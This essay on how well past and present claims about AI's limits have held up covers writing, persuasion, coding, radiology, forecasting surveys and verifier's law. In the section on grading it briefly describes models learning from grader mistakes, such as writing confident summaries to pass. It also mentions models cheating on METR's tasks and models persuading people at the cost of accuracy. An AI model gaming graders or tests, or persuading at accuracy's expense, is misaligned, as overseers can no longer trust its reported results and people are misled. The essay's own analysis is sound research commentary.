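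In the first round, the models worked from instructions and samples of the author's prose. The trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. A closely related paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), put that preference at 82.7%. General readers chose the AI passage as better written 50–62% of the time, depending on the model.

For the second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 authors, one author at a time. The trained readers chose the AI passage for quality about 58% of the time, and general readers about 70%. The extra training had removed many of the clichés that made the AI's writing recognizable. Detection software had flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of these. The typical cost was $81 per author.

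This counts against the claim that "average input yields average output". Frey and Osborne wrote that real progress would need AI that learns from small, curated collections of expert work. One author's collected books are such a collection, and a model that appeared less than a year after their article could learn from them.

The test favored the machines in some ways, however. The human writers had to imitate somebody else's voice, and a plot is less likely to fall apart in 450 words. General readers barely agreed with one another about quality, scoring about 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, so their preference is weak evidence of literary merit. The test also measured imitation, and even good imitation is what Frey called a sequel.

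*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) surveyed earlier comparisons and also found that ordinary readers often prefer AI texts, in one case even to Shakespeare's, while expert judges tend to favour human ones. In a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg with 1,682 participants, readers rated AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026).

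### Less variety

The best evidence that AI still lacks something creative is the similarity among works made with its ideas. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which native and non-native speakers of English wrote creative metaphors. Starting from AI ideas raised individual writers' ratings in most cases but made the metaphors as a group less varied. When people came up with their own ideas and used AI only to polish them, the metaphors stayed varied. The researchers then tried to replace the writers with three families of models. They gave the models personas based on the real participants' backgrounds,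 prompted them in the participants' native languages, and raised the setting that makes a model's word choices more random. Every simulated pool of metaphors was less varied than every human pool, and raising the randomness further produced only garbled text.

Using several companies' models doesn't add much variety either. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that careful prompting could make single ideas more novel, but that different models kept producing similar ones, mostly digital gadgets and services.

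Variety is a better basis for a rule than radical novelty, because researchers can measure it without deciding what counts as a masterpiece. But the protection it offered would depend on whether the buyer needs something distinctive. Similarity is a problem for a publisher looking for a new voice, but not for a café that needs one slogan, even if a thousand other cafés would have got a similar one.

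### Do readers want human authors?

Lee's remark about the cancer diagnosis has a parallel in fiction, where readers may care who wrote a story as well as how good it is. Researchers test this by showing everyone the same text and changing only the stated author. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans did this in 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated writing lower when they believed AI had produced it, according to Lewis (2026) in *Selling Advice*. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports an average drop of 6.2%. The drop appeared for both poems and prose, and PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that the stories included some about aliens and robots.

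The strongest contrary result is in *Know Your Author* (2026), where labels made no significant difference to how about 250 readers rated short fiction. But stories labeled human-written still averaged 4.72 and those labeled AI-written 4.52, a gap of about 4%. That is not far from 6.2%, and a study of this size could easily miss an effect so small.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked 654 people to assess the opening of a story and then say how much money or work they would give to read the rest. The AI label lowered their opinion of the story but not how much they would give. The preference for human authors therefore looks too weak to keep most commercial writing human by itself.

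### Persuasion, empathy and negotiation

The 2013 argument about social intelligence relied partly on chatbots' failure to pass for people. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knows internet culture, and 36% of the time without that role.

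AI also does well at persuasion, one of the nine ratings in the 2013 classifier. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that weren't tied. Without those facts, it did about as well as people. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues offered human persuaders cash bonuses for steering quiz-takers towards particular answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still succeeded more often, by about 8 percentage points. It was better at steering people towards both right and wrong answers. In a study of almost 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make their claims less accurate, a tradeoff that in sales might win customers at first but lose them later.

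The evidence on empathy is more divided. In four experiments with 556 people, Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria de Mello and Michael Inzlicht found that readers rated AI replies to personal troubles as more compassionate than human ones, including replies from trained crisis-line workers. But Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 people all received AI replies, some of them labeled as written by a human. People found the same kind of reply more supportive when they thought a person had written it, and they usually chose a person when they wanted emotional contact.

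In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College tested whether talking to a therapy chatbot helps adults with mental health problems. Of the 210 participants, some used the chatbot for four weeks while the rest waited, and staff monitored the conversations for safety. Among users diagnosed with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average. The trial doesn't show how the chatbot compares with a therapist, because nobody saw one as part of the study.

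Good evidence on negotiation is scarcer. Meta's 2022 system Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players bargain in private and often betray one another, and scored more than twice the human average. But when Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office in 2025, employees talked it into discounts and free items, and the shop lost money. Haggling with people who can come back every day with a new story is closer to real commerce than a board game is, though newer models may well be harder to fool.

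Nearly all of these studies use text, and most last only minutes. They show that Frey and Osborne's 2013 rule was wrong about remote conversation, as the two had concluded by 2023. They barely test the narrower claim about in-person relationships. Lee may still be right that AI has no compassion, but people often rate its messages as compassionate, and in some jobs that perception may be what matters.

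### Software engineering, a misjudged occupation

In 2013, Frey and Osborne's classifier gave application developers a 4.2% chance of automation and systems developers 13%. Yet the same study says that "even the work of software engineers may soon largely be computerisable." Frey and Osborne expected that algorithms would eventually learn from large databases of code to write programs to a person's specification. That is a good description of Codex, which OpenAI released in 2021. By 2023, Frey and Osborne were citing software engineers as one of the occupations they had found to be at low risk.

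The study's written argument was a better guide than its numbers because it covered things the nine ratings leave out. The classifier put programmers near painters and novelists because their work demands originality, but none of the ratings measures how many examples of the work exist or how easily somebody can check the result. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, and a computer can run a program and test it. The study argues that creative work is hard to automate because people can't state clearly what makes it good. For much software, people can state this clearly, because the program has to pass its tests.

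Controlled trials of coding tools gave mixed results at first. Frey and Osborne cited one in which programmers with GitHub's Copilot, an AI assistant, finished a task 56% faster than those without it. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR later tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and saw signs of a speed-up, but by then many developers didn't want to work without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

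AI has since moved well beyond assisting programmers. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. But writing code is only part of the job. Engineers also decide what to build, direct the agents and take responsibility for the result. So the 4.2% could still be a reasonable estimate of the chance that machines will take over the entire job by the early 2030s, yet be a very poor guide to which tasks they would learn.

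Employment matched the classifier's predictions fairly well for a decade. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of software developers rose from about 1.0 million in 2012 to about 1.7 million in 2023. The number of computer programmers, who mainly turn other people's designs into code and whom the classifier put at 48%, fell from about 340,000 to 140,000. Most of this change happened before language models could write useful programs, so it is weak evidence about AI. Employers had moved some programming abroad, and many people with the title of programmer probably became developers.

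In a more recent study of payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers' employment held up. AI is a plausible cause, since it is best at the small, well-defined tasks that companies used to give to new staff. But technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and economists still disagree about how much of the fall each explains.

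## Whether past failures count against new claims of limits

Software engineering is one of many kinds of work in which AI has done more than a published rule allowed. People often bring up such cases when somebody names a new limit, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have claimed many limits on what AI can do, and most of those limits fell.
2. The limits fell for reasons that still apply.
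3. So the limits that people claim today will probably fall too.

Whether the first premise is true depends on which claims one counts, and whether the second is true depends on why each limit fell. Even if both are true, the conclusion doesn't establish when a limit will fall, and someone choosing a career needs to know whether it will last three years or thirty.

### Which predictions people remember

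When AI does something that someone said it never would, the failed claim makes a good story. People have little reason to repeat a claim that still holds, so a list of famous failures can't show what share of all such claims failed.

Predictions of fast progress have a similar problem. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of when machines would match people. About 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one man interviewed in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists had co-founded the institute that assembled the collection. Muehlhauser suspected that people from other social circles would have found quite different forecasts.

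A fairer test starts from a list of tasks that somebody wrote before anyone knew the outcomes, and scores every item on it.

### Thirty-two milestones

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) lists 32 milestones for AI, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. For the survey, 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences were contacted in 2016, and 352 replied. At least 24 people answered for each milestone. The forecasts are about capability, because respondents estimated when a milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-equipped labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

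Some respondents named the year by which they thought a milestone had a 50% chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible within a set number of years. Answers to the two versions of the question should agree, but often didn't. In an example from Levermore (2023), the median respondent to the first version gave an AI-composed top-40 song a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, while the median respondent to the second gave it only 27.5%.

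Levermore scored all 32 milestones about six and a half years after the survey. By his estimate, the researchers had expected about nine to have happened, and ten had. He also calculated a Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to happen 1.5 times as slowly (0.27) or 1.5 times as fast (0.29).

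In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander also checked the list in 2023 and counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue. This is good evidence against the idea that experts always underestimate AI. But he and Levermore used only the first version of the question. On that version, researchers expected AI to write a good high school history essay by 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right. The median forecast for the essay was 2026 when Grace and colleagues combined both versions.

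The table uses the combined medians and adds what has happened since.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the video game *Angry Birds* | 2019 | Still not done in 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not done by 2023; robots have since folded clothes in demonstrations, but slowly |
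| Write a history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2023 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | 2026, judging by a longer race |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university maths contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Largely by 2026 |

The forecast about running was fairly good. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that a robot finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reports that it ran without remote control. Its average pace was about 12 minutes per 5 km, faster than any human has run that distance.

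The two maths forecasts were wrong by decades. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam, where the top student scored 90. The theorem milestone required AI to work autonomously and come up with the theorems itself, so a strict judge might not count it yet. But AI has produced proofs that settle problems that were open for decades.

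### The second and third surveys

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, repeated it in 2022 with the same wording, and the new forecasts turned out much less accurate. Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than the new median and none that came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 milestones should have come that early.

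Some of these errors were about what AI had already done. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027. Respondents also expected five other milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT met them three months after the survey.

The count of zero late milestones means little, though, because Alexander checked in 2023 and the earliest of the new medians was 2024. At that point, every milestone had either been met early or was still open.

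Alexander suspects that many respondents named a distance that sounded reasonable, such as five to ten years for a task that seemed moderately hard. That answer happened to be about right in 2016 but was much too late in 2022. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, about half the shift expected if everyone had answered this way.

For the third survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Forecasts for 21 of the 32 original milestones were earlier than in 2022, but the researchers still expected mathematics to take a long time. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, their median forecast was 22 years until AI could prove publishable theorems and 27 years until it could solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium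 Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem, and the computer-checked proof that Alpöge found with Claude came three years after the survey, in November 2026.

### Forecasters who were too slow, and some who were too fast

AI researchers may know the technology well without being good at forecasting. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Across four AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and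 specialists 24.6%.

The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So their error about AI probably reflects something particular to AI, or at least to the four tests, which are all exams in subjects such as maths and reading.

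A later panel made a similar mistake about programming. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of problems on a difficult coding benchmark by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems, but the set changes over time and later ones could be harder.

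People who expected very fast progress have made the opposite error. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. The group had expected a score of 85% on a software-repair benchmark by the middle of that year, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

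A public survey of forecasts for 2025 did better. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey's combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the participants as mostly junior and inclined to expect advanced AI soon. Their success could mean that they understood AI better, or that they had always expected fast progress and it happened to be fast in 2025.

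### The optimists of the 1960s

The longest record of overestimates comes from the founders of AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for machines far cleverer than people to about 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser puts the peak of this optimism between 1956 and 1973.

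Some of the most famous examples are less extreme than they look. People often quote Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that require them to adapt to rough surroundings, solve some kinds of problems or serve customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found several plain errors in the article, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

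Most colleagues of the boldest AI optimists seem to have been more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50. People remember the boldest predictions, whether optimistic or sceptical.

Other old predictions were wrong for decades and then came true. Brooks (1988), in *AI*, cited the computer scientist Edmund Berkeley as an example of inflated expectations for imagining in 1949 that machines would work as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he noted that machines now did the first two jobs. He still thought the prediction had been unjustified, since Berkeley had based it on how fast computers could multiply and could not have known when such machines would come.

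These errors are weak evidence that any limit is permanent, but much better evidence that the argument from past failures can't show when a limit will be overcome.

### The radiologists

In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. His forecast is the best-known recent overestimate of AI, and the ten years ended in 2026.

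Software quickly caught up with radiologists on some scans. In a Google study published in January 2020, a neural network judged mammograms from 500 women more accurately than any of six radiologists. In a later Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI supported the screening but radiologists made the final decisions. This approach found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and reduced the work of reading the scans by 44%.

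AI did much worse on a wider range of scans. In September 2025, researchers gave radiologists and general-purpose models 50 difficult cases, including X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, and GPT-5, the best of the models, 30%. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap. Hinton's forecast had come true for some mammograms after four years, but after nine it was still wrong about radiology as a whole.

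His advice was worse than his forecast. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology. The Mayo Clinic, which uses AI heavily, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016. One reason is that radiologists spend only about 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that, it would free 18% of their working time, which a modest rise in scans could fill.

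Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That may be right, but a medical student who took his advice in 2016 would have given up a well-paid career in radiology with plenty of jobs. Someone who trained as a translator because of a rule of thumb that computers couldn't handle language would have made the opposite mistake.

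### Limits that have held

No improvement in AI will remove a limit that follows from a correct proof. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, so it runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever".
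3. Give D its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever. If H predicts that D will run forever, D stops.
4. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

No algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. We can infer very little from this about which jobs AI can do, because people can't do it for every program either. Software can still prove that many ordinary programs stop, which is usually what an engineer needs.

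Other outcomes are unpredictable because the available facts don't determine them. The best example is the Fragile Families Challenge, a study of American families in which 160 teams barely beat a simple formula. The teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. Even for the two easiest outcomes, school grades and material hardship, the best models had a squared error only about 20% lower than guessing the average for everyone. For the other four, including eviction, it was about 5% lower.

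The error in any such prediction has two parts:

average squared error = variation among people with identical records + error in estimating their average

A better algorithm can reduce only the second part. If 10% of families with identical records are later evicted, a perfect model can give each family a 10% chance, but it can't identify which ones will lose their homes. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They traced some of the errors to events after the data were collected and to facts the surveys never recorded, so a more intelligent model using the same records could not have avoided those errors.

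Better records might make predictions more accurate. In 2023, researchers in Denmark trained a network similar to a language model on the health and work records of about six million people. In a test group aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died within four years, it identified who had died with nearly 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because death at that age often follows an illness that is already in the records, while an eviction may follow an unrecorded argument with a landlord. This limit therefore depends on the outcome being predicted and the data available, so it could change without any advance in AI.

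### Four ways to argue for a limit

Whether the second premise holds depends largely on the argument for the limit, because progress that refutes one argument may not affect another.

| Argument | Example | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| From a proof | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. | A mistake in the proof, or evidence that the task or system doesn't meet its assumptions |
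| From a missing ingredient | The programs of the 1960s lacked something that human thought needs. | A system that does the task without the ingredient, or that gains it |
| From current performance | No AI could solve the hardest problem in the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. | A newer system that solves comparable problems it hasn't seen |
| From what people find hard | Few people can prove a new theorem, so machines will take much longer to do that than to write a novel. | Tasks on which the order of difficulty is different for machines, ideally from a sample that nobody selected to make the point |

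Arguments based on a proof usually go wrong because people apply the proof too widely. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks can't do certain tasks. A single-layer network, for example, can't tell whether exactly one of two switches is on. Networks with more layers can, but funding for neural network research soon dwindled to almost nothing, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove, rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser replies that the human brain is intelligent despite the theorem, so a machine could be too.

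A claim that AI lacks a necessary ingredient can be right about one method and wrong about machines in general. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI of his time in a 1965 report, and Muehlhauser judged the criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant a computer running the hand-written symbolic programs then in use. Language models, which run on digital computers, do some of those things. Past failures are only a rough guide to new claims, because the ingredients differ. Explicit rules turned out to be unnecessary for driving, while intermediate steps did help with reasoning and developers found an easy way to add them. Neither case shows how hard it will be to give robots a good sense of touch.

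Current performance is the weakest of the four grounds for claiming a lasting limit. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, a year after every system had failed its hardest problem. Its author had also asked whether AI could turn a one-paragraph request into an original text adventure with ten hours of first-rate play, and in mid-2026 AI clearly couldn't. The second premise is most convincing for limits like these, because they disappear as systems improve, and systems are still improving quickly.

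Judging how hard a task will be for AI by how hard people find it has misled optimists as well as sceptics. Some early AI scientists thought that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, because great chess seemed to demand so much of it. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems, a gap that is already wrong regardless of when AI writes such a novel.

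### The limits that are left

Even if most past limits fell, the ones that remain may be harder than average. Suppose people claim 100 limits. Half are soft, each with an 80% chance of falling in any decade, and half are hard, each with a 10% chance. After ten years, 45 will have fallen on average, 40 soft and 5 hard. Of the 55 that remain, only 10 are soft, so about 12 or 13 should fall in the next decade. That is about 23%, down from 45%, even though AI improved just as quickly in both decades.

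The numbers are invented, and AI research has sped up, which weakens the example's conclusion. But the example is still a reason to treat old limits and new ones differently. Folding laundry was on the 2016 list with a median forecast of 2022, and roboticists have worked on such tasks for decades, so it has outlasted many attempts. A weakness found in this year's models has hardly been tested, and the record of similar weaknesses suggests that many will be gone within a year or two.

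## Rules of thumb in use today

In 2025 and 2026, four of the most common rules of thumb about AI's limits are that it masters whatever people can check, that it lacks judgment where feedback is slow or unclear, that it recombines ideas but doesn't originate them, and that it can't learn on the job as a person does. Unlike Ng or Chollet, the people who made these claims had already seen models that reason in steps.

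### AI masters what people can check

In 2025, Jason Wei, who had led Google's 2022 study of chain of thought, proposed "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Under this rule, the ease of training AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei added that every task "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI".

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made much the same claim in an essay that November. Willison (2025) quotes him as calling verifiability the "most predictive feature" for judging what AI can automate. Karpathy wrote that ordinary software "easily automates what you can specify", while trained networks easily automate "what you can verify". His claim about ordinary software is almost exactly the routine-work rule of 2003.

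Wei listed five conditions that make a task easy to verify. The table applies them to three tasks, the last of which is Wei's own example of something easy to propose but slow to check.

| Condition | Fix a software bug that has tests | Invent a better way to train a model | Find out whether a new diet is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good result is | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
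| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, often hours or days | No, years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, at a high cost | Only with many volunteers |
| The check closely tracks quality | Usually | Fairly well | Poorly |
| Results can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Yes | Roughly |

Reinforcement learning depends on scored attempts, so a model improves faster when scores are plentiful and accurate. Running 1,000 checks at a time produces about 17 million scores a day if each check takes five seconds, but only 1,000 scores a year if each takes a year. Karpathy described this as the extent to which an AI can "practice" something.

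Grading needs to be accurate because a model can learn from the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and 10 are right. The grader passes 9 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones, so two-thirds of the attempts it rewards are wrong. If the grader's mistakes are random, right attempts still pass far more often than wrong ones (90% versus 20%), so training works, but more slowly. But if the grader always passes answers that end with a confident summary, the model will learn to write confident summaries.

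People can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a maths contest and a thorough set of tests for a program. Once somebody has written them, checking each new attempt takes almost no effort.

### Graders that are themselves models

Developers are now trying to extend this method to work that no simple program can score. DeepSeek did this with the model that scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam. A correct final answer is weak evidence that a proof is sound, so DeepSeek trained one model to mark written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and used the marks to train another to write proofs. It also trained the first model not to invent faults, by checking whether its criticisms were real.

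A different approach breaks a vague goal into small questions. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical advice, OpenAI had 262 doctors write more than 48,000 criteria for grading replies in 5,000 conversations. One criterion is whether the reply tells the user to call an ambulance. A model can judge fairly easily whether a reply meets each criterion, even though nobody can write a program that recognises good medical advice. Kim adds in *Rethinking verifiability* that an agent can benefit from creating checks on parts of a problem while it works.

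These graders probably let AI practise more tasks, but nobody knows how many more. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out the view that model judges and simulated research environments won't be enough to train AI to do research. The Remote Labor Index's AI judge was too lenient with the newest agents, which is a good reason for caution. Proofs are easier to grade because mathematicians mostly agree about which ones are wrong.

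### How well verifier's law has held up

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the law. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. A fourth measure, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems without outside tools, showed no speedup. But that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speedup could have gone undetected.

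General models still fail at some tasks whose results are easy to check. Anyone can check a clock reading at a glance, and a simulator can instantly count the dishes in a rack, yet models did badly at both tasks in 2026. Wei could answer that no company had tried hard to train models on them, which is plausible for clocks because a small dedicated network learned to read them in 2022. But if every failure can be explained by a lack of effort, no result could disprove the law.

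Wei at least gave a rough deadline, writing in 2025 that any solvable problem that met all five conditions would be solved within "the next few years". Refuting the law by then would require a task that people do reliably, that a computer can score in seconds, and on which several leading companies have trained models for years without matching people. An unsolved maths problem would not refute it, because the problem may have no solution.

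*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for properties that predict which of METR's tasks AI does well on and found no clear pattern. Rough estimates of how long the tasks take humans, and cheating by models, may have hidden one. METR also designed its older tasks to be scored by computer, so they provide little evidence about how well AI does on tasks that can't be scored that way.

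Verifier's law is close to Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's 2017 criterion of clear feedback. It has a firmer basis than a list of what today's models fail at, because training needs a reliable score. But it is a claim about training by reward. If someone found a method that learned as much from ten scores as current methods do from ten million, slow checks would matter much less.

### AI lacks judgment where feedback is slow or unclear

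Wei's law covers tasks people can check. Many people add that AI does badly at all other tasks, which is a separate claim about what AI cannot do. Karpathy came close to this claim when he wrote that creative and strategic tasks, among others, "lag by comparison". He thought AI had to gain such abilities by imitating people or through skills that happened to carry over from other training.

No one person seems to have originated this rule. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) is typical in saying that models "remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding". The article, which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A laboratory may need two years to find out whether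 its choice worked, and it still won't know what the alternatives would have produced.

METR tested this directly in November 2026. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is its own staff's job, and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The second test was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of rated arguments that METR (2026) had used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. The result is hard to interpret because philosophers often disagree about which arguments are good. A model that rates an argument differently from the human raters may have poor judgment, or may have noticed something they missed.

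According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can clear METR's bar without being useful. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on other hard-to-score tasks. Matt Putz, one of those colleagues, expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish. Experts have to read every attempt, and two verbal grades a year apart don't give a rate of improvement to extrapolate.

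Evidence from ordinary work mostly supports the rule. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon, about 12 minutes at 80% success, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. Poor judgment is one possible reason for the weaker results. Real tasks also depend on facts nobody wrote down, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible.

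AI research itself seems to be evidence against the rule, since it involves a lot of judgment and AI has apparently sped it up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

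Even a twofold speed-up doesn't require AI to have good judgment. If AI makes some of the work k times faster and leaves a share s unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a quarter of research is judgment that AI can't help with. If AI triples the speed of everything else, the whole process goes twice as fast. It could never go more than four times as fast, however good AI became at the rest. So a speed-up well beyond twofold would be more informative than the current one.

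The rule also combines two problems that can occur separately. Forecasting has slow feedback, but everyone can eventually see what happened, and a model can practise on thousands of old questions if its training text predates the answers. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and the best model scored 0.101, where lower is better. The institute projected that models would catch up in about November 2026. There is no comparable archive of answered questions for deciding which evaluation METR should build next.

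A good test would mix AI-designed evaluations with proposals from METR's own staff and hide who wrote which. The rule would fail if the researchers adopted both kinds at about the same rate. METR could repeat the test every year. For now the rule rests mainly on current performance, because the argument about feedback explains why progress might be slow but not why it would stop. The rule most resembles Frey and Osborne's 2013 view that creative work is safe because nobody can say exactly what makes it good.

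### AI recombines but does not originate

This is the oldest of the four ideas. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", because it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Her reason no longer holds now that computers can learn from data, but people still suspect that they can't originate anything.

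Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote in his 2025 essay "The Einstein AI Model" that AI companies were building "very obedient students, not revolutionaries". In his view, language models fill gaps between things people already know, while a great scientist asks questions that nobody else has thought of or dared to ask. He blamed training and testing methods that reward models for correctly answering questions whose answers are already known. His claim about filling gaps is very close to Chollet's argument that a network handles only inputs near its training examples.

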